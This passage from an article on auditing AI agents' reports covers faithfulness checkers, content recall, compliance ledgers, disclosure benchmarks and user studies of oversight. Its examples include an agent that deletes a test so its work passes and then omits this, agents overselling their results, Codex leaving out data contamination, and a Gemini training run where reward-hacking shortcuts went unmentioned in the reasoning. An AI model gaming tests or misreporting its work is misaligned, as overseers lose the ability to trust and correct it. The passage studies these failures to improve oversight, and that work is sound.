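If 1% of claims are unfaithful, 1,000 claims contain ten unfaithful ones. FaithDetector would flag about nine of them, along with about 22 of the 990 faithful claims, so only 28% of the claims it flagged would be unfaithful. With the plain prompt, the figure would be about 13%. As unfaithful claims become rarer, a claim that passes the check is more likely to be faithful, but mostly because there are fewer unfaithful claims to find. Even without any check, a set of ten claims would include an unfaithful one only about 10% of the time.

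When unfaithful claims are rare, small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate also greatly change the estimated share of alarms that are correct. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true false-alarm rate of 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, all of the judge's alarms would be correct at a rate of zero, but only 55% at a rate of 3.6%. FaithDetector's rate is more precise because it comes from 1,872 faithful claims, but if 1% of claims were unfaithful, the share of correct alarms could still be between about 23% and 34%.

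Low rates do occur in practice. Transluce also ran its judge on 3,627 of its own coding sessions and found overselling in 5.7% of them and severe cases in 0.1%, compared with 34.7% and 1.8% in SWE-chat. These are shares of sessions, not of claims, and the two groups may have used different models for different work. But the overselling rate differed sixfold between two groups of users under the same judge, so a team can't assume that a pass or an alarm is as likely to be correct for its own agents as it was in the published test. To find out, the team would have to label a random sample of its agents' claims, including some that the checker passed.

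## What a faithful summary can leave out

Even a checker that made no mistakes would test only the claims in a summary. The billing summary would therefore pass if its sentence about the accounts department were removed, even though it never mentions the deleted test.

### Claim precision and content recall

Two fractions separate support from omission. Let *C* be the set of claims in the summary, and let *F* be a list of facts in the source record that the reader needs, where each fact *f* has a weight $w_f$. Then

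$$\text{claim precision} = \frac{\text{claims in } C \text{ that the record supports}}{\text{all claims in } C}, \qquad \text{content recall} = \frac{\sum_{f \in F} w_f\, I(f)}{\sum_{f \in F} w_f}$$

where *I(f)* is 1 if a reader could learn *f* from the summary and 0 otherwise. A summary satisfies the strict rule when its claim precision is 1.

The shortened billing summary says that the agent changed how `billing.py` rounds totals and that the last test run before the push had no failures. Its claim precision is 1. Its content recall depends on who is reading:

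| Reader | Facts on the list | Content recall |
|---|---|---|
| Manager counting finished jobs | The rounding change and the push | 1 |
| Colleague who wants the main events | Those two, plus the first run's failure, the deleted test and the clean last run | 0.6 |
| Engineer approving the change | The same five, with the deletion weighted six times as heavily as each of the others | 0.3 |
| Auditor asking whether agents remove tests | The deleted test | 0 |

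Precision doesn't need such a list, because the summary determines what to check. To calculate recall, someone first has to decide which facts matter, because a source record contains far more of them than anyone wants to read. Even the eight-line log shows that the agent opened one file before another and that the suite shrank from 42 tests to 41. Giving every action equal weight is also a decision, and a poor one here, because opening a file would count as much as deleting a test. This is one reason the small share of actions that coding agents mention in their reports is weak evidence of whether the reports are adequate. Anthropic's raters decided what mattered case by case when they judged whether a summary captured everything important.

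### Copied sentences that mislead

A summariser that only copies sentences from its source can't invent anything, but its summaries can still be unfaithful. *Extractive is not Faithful* tested this in 2022 with simple systems that selected sentences, or parts of sentences, from news articles. People checked 1,600 of these summaries for five kinds of problem and found at least one problem in 30.3% of them.

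| Problem | Share of summaries | Does the source still support the text? |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "that" refers to something different than in the article | 3.9% | No |
| Such a word has no clear reference | 15.4% | Yes |
| Joining two passages creates a false connection | 1.1% | No |
| A passage lacks the context it depends on | 10.7% | Yes |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% | Yes |

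One article was about a team that planned to collect rubbish on Mount Everest, where more than 200 climbers had died trying to reach the summit. A summary put the fragment "to clean up the trash" directly after the statement that more than 200 climbers had died.

At most 5.0% of the summaries contained a claim that the source didn't support. At least 25.3% therefore had problems only in text that followed from the source, and a perfect entailment metric would have passed them. Many of these problems were mild, such as a pronoun with no clear reference. The 4.9% in the last row are closest to the billing case, because their choice of content gave readers a wrong impression.

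ROUGE, QuestEval and FactCC had little or no correlation with the human labels, and BERTScore did somewhat better. FactCC's result is unsurprising because it was trained to treat copied sentences as correct. A new metric that checks separately for unclear references, broken connections and changes of sentiment performed best. The two systems that tried to cover the right content, by choosing passages that overlapped with a human-written summary, had the most problems, and taking the first three sentences of the document produced the fewest.

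An extract from the billing log could consist of lines 3, 7 and 8, copied exactly. These lines record the rounding edit, a run with 41 passes and no failures, and the push of "both changed files". Most readers would infer that the edit had passed the original tests. The only clue to the deletion is the word "both", because only one changed file appears in the extract.

### Questions written after the summary

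Another way to judge a summary is to see which questions a reader can answer from it. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps for compliance auditing, in which an organisation checks stored runs against rules it may have adopted after the runs took place.

1. A writer model reads the record of a run once and produces a ledger, a short factual account of the agent's actions and their results. The writer doesn't see any rules, and its instructions forbid it to judge the agent.
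2. A reader model receives one rule and the ledger, without the original record. It rates from 1 to 10 how suspicious the run looks under that rule.

For comparison, the reader model also rated each run from the full record. The writer and reader were both Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. The most successful ledgers were prose accounts of about 1,100 tokens, while the typical record of an office task had 27,800. Scripts used the tool logs to determine which rules each run had broken.

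The table shows how often a randomly chosen violation received a higher rating than a randomly chosen compliant run. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Type of run and rule | Prose ledger | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, one forbidden action | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Office tasks, rules that combine several facts | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Customer service, one forbidden action | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Customer service, the same rules in plainer words | 0.92 | 0.77 |
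| Operating a computer, one broad rule | 0.77 | 0.90 |

In the main tests, the ledger did significantly better than the full record on four of the eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the other four. Checking an office run against eight rules also took about a fifth as many tokens with the ledger as with the full record, including the tokens used to write the ledger.

A ledger can't contain evidence that the record lacks, so its advantage must come from being easier to read. When the researchers had the model list the relevant actions in the full record before deciding, they no longer found a significant difference. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of losing information with the effect of easier reading, and a ledger may perform as well as the full record even if it leaves out important evidence.

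Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, and checked whether the ledgers recorded that detail alongside the action. Prose ledgers did so in 71% of cases. Ledgers with fixed sections did so in 30%, or 57% after the researchers trained the writer. One sectioned ledger put ten purchases on a single line and left out an amount. A statement that the agent made ten purchases could be faithful and still be useless for checking a spending limit.

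The ledgers failed in three situations:

- *Long tool outputs.* When agents operated a computer, most of the record consisted of file contents and command output, and the ledgers left out evidence that the reader could use in the full record. Adding the actions that had changed something to a sectioned ledger recovered about three-quarters of the loss, but made the text nearly as long as the record.
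- *Message content.* Two rules depended on what a message said, for example whether it passed on someone's private information. On these the ledger scored 0.127 lower than the full record.
- *Who acted.* In a telecoms test, customers could change settings themselves. The ledgers often recorded such changes without saying who had made them, and the reader then blamed the agent.

Even where the ledgers worked well, the reader missed many violations. At a threshold that allowed at most 10% false alarms, it caught 60% of violations of the office rules that combine several facts, while a larger model with the full record caught 45%. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original records, because a fact left out of a ledger is unavailable to every later check.

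A team could test its own summaries in this way. For the billing run, it might ask whether the agent removed any tests and whether it changed any files that the user hadn't mentioned. The useful result is the number of questions that readers can answer from the log but not from the summary. Readers should be allowed to answer that they can't tell from the summary, since otherwise they may assume that no tests were deleted just because the summary doesn't mention any. The team still has to decide what matters when it chooses the questions, but a summariser that hasn't seen them can't tailor its summary to them. The team can also add a question after each new incident.

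### Finding decisions that nobody disclosed

Questions only help if someone thinks to ask them. Sun and colleagues tested whether language models could find important undisclosed decisions without being told what to look for. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 cases each. One part uses the altered software described earlier, in which the code contradicts its documentation but passes its tests. In another, the researchers left the software unchanged but deleted requirements from the documentation, so the model has to notice behaviour that the documentation no longer specifies.

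The third part of the benchmark is closest to reading an agent's log. It uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat, cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The model must name the decision the user most needed to confirm. The objection helps show which decision mattered, but this method can't include decisions that users never noticed. The benchmark also separates decisions an agent must disclose from those merely worth disclosing. The first group includes any decision that would probably have changed the user's choice, which is a reasonable test for what belongs on a recall list.

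Eight models read the sessions, and two LLM judges scored how well each answer matched the reference decision. Average scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1. Sun and colleagues then reorganised the record by task, linking each request to the agent's actions and responses. This improved most models' scores, but the best average rose only to 0.52.

These scores come from an easier task than real oversight, because the prompt told the models that every session contained such a decision. In a separate test, three models had to determine whether a session contained anything the agent should have disclosed. Half of the 100 sessions did.

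| Model | Record | Flagged when disclosure was needed | Flagged when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Reorganised | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Reorganised | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Reorganised | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged almost every session, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it could distinguish the sessions that needed disclosure from the others. GLM-5.3 distinguished them best when it had the reorganised record, but still missed nearly half of those that needed disclosure. The models ran with reasoning off or set low, and stronger settings might improve the results.

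The three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of sessions in the shortest third, but in only 42% of those in the longest third. The sessions also differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

Sun and colleagues also built a review tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared its work with and without the tool on five research tasks. In one, Codex chose among versions of a classifier. Without the tool, it accurately reported that the best version had raised its measured accuracy from 71.67% to 75.00%, but it didn't report that 8 of the 80 extra training examples came from altered copies of the data used to measure accuracy. A faithfulness metric should pass the accuracy claim, although the omission makes the improvement untrustworthy. With the tool, Codex traced the examples to their source and kept the original classifier.

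In another task, Codex didn't mention that a backup procedure had changed how the experiment generated random numbers. When the tool prompted Codex to correct this and rerun the experiment, the new method still beat the old one. So a change like this can deserve disclosure even if it doesn't affect the conclusion. Sun and colleagues chose tasks based on known problems and ran each one only once under each condition, so the cases illustrate what can go wrong without showing how often it does.

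### Whether people make better decisions

Disclosure helps only if people use the information well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

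The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants liked seeing the assumptions, and several wanted to know more about what the agent had failed to find.

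For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that combined the requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original display | New display |
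|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Seconds taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |

The new display didn't help people catch more wrong answers. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the original display. The gain was 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. The overall rise in confidence is also uncertain. The evidence is somewhat stronger for wrong answers that people accepted, where confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 1.88).

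The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record described as complete, even if the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A high faithfulness score beside a summary might have a similar effect on an overseer, although the study didn't test this.

### When the record is incomplete

A summary can include everything important in the record and still mislead if the record is wrong or incomplete. During the first of these user studies, the agent's log showed three items added to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. A summary that repeated this error would still have been faithful to the log.

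Training can also make an agent's written reasoning less complete. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to a high score instead of doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

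Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 89 would have appeared in the reasoning and 11 would not. By the end there would be 126, with about 80 in the reasoning and 46 left out. Someone who read only the reasoning would see a modest fall from 89 to 80, although the model was taking more shortcuts.

A summary faithful to that reasoning would leave out the same 46 shortcuts, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the omission. Some of the shortcuts might still be visible in the model's code or tool calls, so a summariser needs those as well as the reasoning. The billing agent wrote nothing about why it deleted the test, but line 6 of the log records the deletion.
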